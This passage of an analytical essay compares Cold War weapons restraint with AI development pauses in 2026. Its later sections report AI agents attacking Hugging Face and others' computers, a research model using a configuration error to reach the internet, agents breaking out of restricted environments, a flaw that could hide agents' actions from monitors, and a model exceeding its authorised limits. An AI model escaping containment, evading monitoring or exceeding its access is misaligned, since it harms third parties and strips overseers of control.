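The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests because they disagreed about inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It asked for 20 visits a year and later treated eight to ten as enough. Kennedy would have considered five, but Khrushchev offered two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, accepted that some cheating might go unnoticed but thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty.

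The two sides could agree to stop testing in the atmosphere because tests there caused most of the fallout and each country could detect them from outside the other's territory. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground. In April, the American military chiefs had argued that only testing in every environment could keep the country ahead. They accepted the treaty on the condition that testing continue and monitoring improve.

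The arms race continued, with the American stockpile peaking at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. The superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

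One of Kennedy's main aims for the test ban treaty was to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and he particularly wanted to stop China from becoming one. China and France refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. Fallout made a treaty popular and shaped what it banned, but concern about rivals was also a major motive, and countries that still needed tests to build an arsenal ignored it.

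### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, whether or not anyone else did. The country would destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the army had destroyed most of the stockpile.

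In his statement, Nixon described a shared hazard, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The government review that preceded it, which his national security adviser Henry Kissinger had ordered in May, focused more on whether the weapons were useful. Officials doubted that commanders could rely on weapons whose effects depended on the wind and took days to appear. The military chiefs wanted to keep the option, but Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to end the offensive programme.

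Nuclear weapons made Nixon's decision easier. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anybody used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger, argued that a rich nuclear power had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Nixon also faced political pressure. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon exempted tear gas and herbicides from his decision and kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation.

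The public reasons were not entirely convincing. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that weapons released from aircraft could infect people across very large areas, so they may have been more effective than officials implied. Most of the American agents, such as anthrax and tularaemia, do not spread easily between people, so a global epidemic was less likely than Nixon suggested. A change in the wind could still have hurt American troops, however.

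The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned these weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and from about 1973 the Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on smallpox and plague, which spread between people and could have spread back to Soviet cities. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued.

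The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program even after the program had killed Soviet citizens and the United States had given up such weapons. This is how a state would behave in a prisoner's dilemma, where it gains by keeping the weapon whatever its rival does. But Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they may have been in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop only if it is assured that the other will too. In that case, inspections might have changed their minds.

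Giving up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept them does not seem to have harmed the United States. Historians know of no Soviet attack or threat against it that relied on biological weapons, and an American stockpile would have added little to a nuclear arsenal that could already destroy the Soviet Union. But Americans were more exposed than their government realised. The United States ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and learned how large the Soviet programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In a war, that ignorance could have led to many deaths. Keeping American germ weapons would not have reduced the danger much, whereas better intelligence and more vaccines would have.

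### What holding back cost

Restraint was easier when it required giving up little. Nixon gave up a weapon for which he had a substitute, and the signatories of the 1963 test ban eliminated most of their fallout while keeping their bombs. In 1942, stopping could have led to a German victory. The physicists never had to stop, because they calculated that the danger was below Compton's limit, and nobody knows whether he would have kept to that limit if the danger had exceeded it.

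This makes it difficult to judge how much the shared danger contributed. A government that finds a weapon useless has reason to give it up whether or not it is dangerous, and may still emphasise the danger in public because it is a more appealing reason. A fair test would need a weapon that was both extremely useful and likely to destroy its owner, and none of these weapons met both conditions. Fallout and escaped anthrax did far less harm than people fear from a superintelligence. The physicists were able to show by calculation that the one danger on that scale did not exist, which nobody can yet do for AI.

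Proposals to allow useful AI but ban superintelligence resemble the 1963 test ban treaty because they try to remove the hazard and keep most of the benefit. Whether a state could give up superintelligence as Nixon gave up biological weapons depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still deter a rival that had superintelligence. Fearon expects that they would, but Aschenbrenner doubts it. Neither superpower gave up its nuclear deterrent in 1958, 1963 or 1969.

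## How belief in the danger changes what developers and governments do

American and Soviet leaders knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, because the United States had destroyed two and both countries tested hundreds more bombs. Nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control of AI in the same way without causing one. A government that considers the danger negligible therefore has no reason to hold back, even if it is about to cause the disaster that others fear.

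To be deterred, a builder must also believe that the danger applies to its own system. Suppose a company thinks AI carries a 20% risk when careless developers build it but only 5% when the company builds it. With the payoffs in the worked example, the company expects to gain 0.5 by building alone, the same as if it thought everyone's risk was 5%. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on how they perceive the danger, but they assume in their model that losing control would be equally bad for both states, and they leave differing beliefs to later work.

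### What researchers and developers believe

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. Roussel and colleagues based their figure of 15% partly on Katja Grace and others' survey of more than 2,700 of them. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Median forecasts of extinction tend to be around 5%. In an older survey, experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%, but that covers much more than extinction. The 15% is a judgement drawn from these numbers, not a survey result.

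At Ikaxas's conservative crossover of 10%, somewhat less than half of the researchers in Grace's survey would hold back from building alone, and the rest would be tempted to build. At a crossover of 1%, even someone who put the danger at 5% would hold back. But the survey asked about AI in general, and the researchers answered it in 2023, before the incidents of 2026.

Several heads of AI companies have put the chance of disaster from AI at 10% or more and carried on building. Amodei (2026) reconciles the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their systems, rather than being fixed. He thinks the right choices could make it very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

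A developer can take the danger very seriously and still go ahead if it believes it can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can do this, or why he expects that it would notice in time if it couldn't. The second objection is more serious, because a promise to stop after finding a problem only helps if the company can find it.

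OpenAI has taken a similar position. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. They gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. A company can sincerely hold this view and keep building as long as it believes its next system will fall short of superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but a perplexity score does not show at what level people would lose control.

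Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of uncontrolled AI is making a moratorium more plausible. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks at a summit in Britain. In a later poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe. Worry has also grown inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 of their employees asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

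These signs of concern predict behaviour poorly. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded his own AI company the same year. Roussel and colleagues count Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety as evidence of political action, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump spoke about AI to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any level. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. He also said that the United States opposed international regulation and "anything to control or stifle SI".

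His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had sounded more cautious nine days earlier. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his prepared remarks on the new dialogue with China that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to in September. Bessent expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He spoke of shared risks, but also of competing for supremacy.

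Xi has said more about control. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But he also wants capable AI to spread. In July he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own, warning that unequal access could create new injustices. If open models make it easier to build dangerous systems, this policy would force everyone to rely on the judgement of more people.

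Neither government has said that it expects a catastrophe or would stop building to prevent one. The most specific agreement from Shenzhen concerns war. Bessent said the leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. An escape from a company's test, like that of OpenAI's agents in July, would not breach this agreement.

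Exchanging testing methods could matter more in the long run, because governments that see the same evidence may reach similar estimates of the danger. At present, each has reason to distrust the other's warnings. Amodei, for example, wants American companies to slow down but also wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that it cannot overtake them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A nuclear power could frighten its enemy with the weapons it had built itself, but someone who wants a rival to fear losing control of AI has to convince the rival that its own system will fail, and the rival can see who would benefit if it believed this.

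### The most optimistic builder decides

Disagreement about the danger matters more when any one of several builders can go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue that it can arise even in a group whose members all want the best for everyone and differ only in their fallible judgments about a risky step.

Suppose that five companies are each able to build a system that is in fact unsafe. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and they make their mistakes independently. The sum is the same as for five projects that each carry a separate 20% risk, so the chance that at least one company goes ahead is

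1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If each company independently has a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 36% with two companies, 67% with five and 89% with ten. To bring the figure for five companies down to 20%, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 4.4%. Having several companies can therefore make the overall risk recklessly high, even if they are all equally careful.

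Requiring a majority to agree would reduce the chance of building the unsafe system from 67% to about 6%, and requiring all five to agree would reduce it to about 0.03%. But if each company had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, a unanimity rule would block a safe system 67% of the time. Some people would accept that loss to avoid extinction. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within ten years, would consider it very large.

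Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that each member should consider what the others' reluctance implies. Suppose a company initially gives a system a 50% chance of being safe, and that it and its four rivals each judge safety correctly 80% of the time. If the company judges from its own tests that the system is safe, its confidence should rise to 80%. If it then learned that all four rivals had independently judged the system dangerous, its confidence should fall below 2%. A company that is alone in wanting to go ahead should therefore doubt its own judgement.

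In a race, companies rarely get such clear information. A rival may build a system it privately thinks is dangerous because it fears coming second, so others can't conclude from its decision that building is safe. Companies that rely on the same tests may also make the same errors, in which case adding more companies would raise the chance that somebody builds by less than if their errors were independent.

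The basic calculation also assumes that everybody wants the same thing, but AI companies want profits and governments want power. These rewards give both a motive to believe optimistic estimates of the danger. People who consider the technology too dangerous are less likely to start a company that builds it, so the builders probably don't represent the full range of informed opinion. If a company stops alone because it is unusually worried, it leaves the decision about whether to build to people who are less worried.

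### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Roussel and colleagues' model gives some support to that condition, because in the model a large lead makes pausing alone much more attractive.

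The attack on Hugging Face in July changed what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by having its attempts scored, on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted hacking tests with outside partners and paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

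On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He said he had changed his mind because of the incident at Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believed that researchers now had something to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

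Amodei asked for slower progress but did not want a halt. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

The Anthropic CEO's rivals accepted the least demanding part of his proposal. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI too would admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the call but later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. None of them announced that he would slow his own research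 in return, and Trump rejected the call to slow down the next day.

Withholding a product does not make the laboratory safer. OpenAI had not released some of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so Musk's alternative would not have prevented the attack. Withholding a product also lets a company use its best system to build the next one while the public uses a weaker one.

OpenAI stopped training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had reached the live internet, but that no route was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. On 22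 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By early December Mowshowitz was calling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model.

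In its latest and longest pause in training, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said on 30 November that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

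### How much time the pauses bought

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, although it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days, so that people can study each model before it helps to build the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but he now writes that he should have described slowing only to 85.

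Häggström supposes that there may be only six more generations of models before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. A 14-day wait before each one would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Even the longer total is optimistic, since a company could do other useful work during each wait and so lose less time.

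According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. That is a real loss, but a company could accept it and still compete.

There is little sign so far that rivals used the pauses to get ahead. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but Google must have trained at least some of them before Anthropic's delay began. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, so that model must also have been nearly ready by then. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models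 the same score. Pauses of 11 days or two weeks are probably too short to show up in such comparisons, and the effect of Anthropic's longer delay should not appear until the company finishes the postponed model in 2027.

Holding back a release seems to have required a greater sacrifice. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general use between February and June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Because the company kept the model, it could still do research, but it lost customers and some of its commercial advantage.

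### Why the companies stopped

The pauses show that AI companies will sometimes stop without a treaty and without waiting for their rivals, but fear of a shared catastrophe may not have been the reason. OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's computers, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of its customers' trust, so it would have good reason to stop and repair its security even if it thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

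Anthropic's delay is better evidence of belief in the danger, because Amodei says no incident caused it. But the delay was also commercially useful. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. Amodei also says that many recruits choose the company for its responsible practices, and that rivals copy those practices once they hear this. The essay came out 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The shares rose about 7% the morning the essay appeared. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but there was no sign that they considered it a serious loss.

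Tech Trenches is more suspicious, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. But the company had disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, in a prospectus that also warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

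It also describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. That is much weaker than Amodei's November proposal to let the authorities block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards. He may have changed his mind in the intervening weeks, or Anthropic may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass.

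A pause can also affect what rivals believe. An author gives up almost nothing by writing an essay, so a rival can dismiss its warnings as an attempt to gain an advantage. A developer that gives up several months of a narrow lead provides better evidence that it thinks the danger is real, but only if the rival can see that the pause happened and that it set the developer back. The pauses of 2026 were short, and outsiders could only partly check them. According to Mowshowitz, even the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI invited in have not received everything that employees can see, because the companies are protecting their trade secrets. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because of the company's own use of AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
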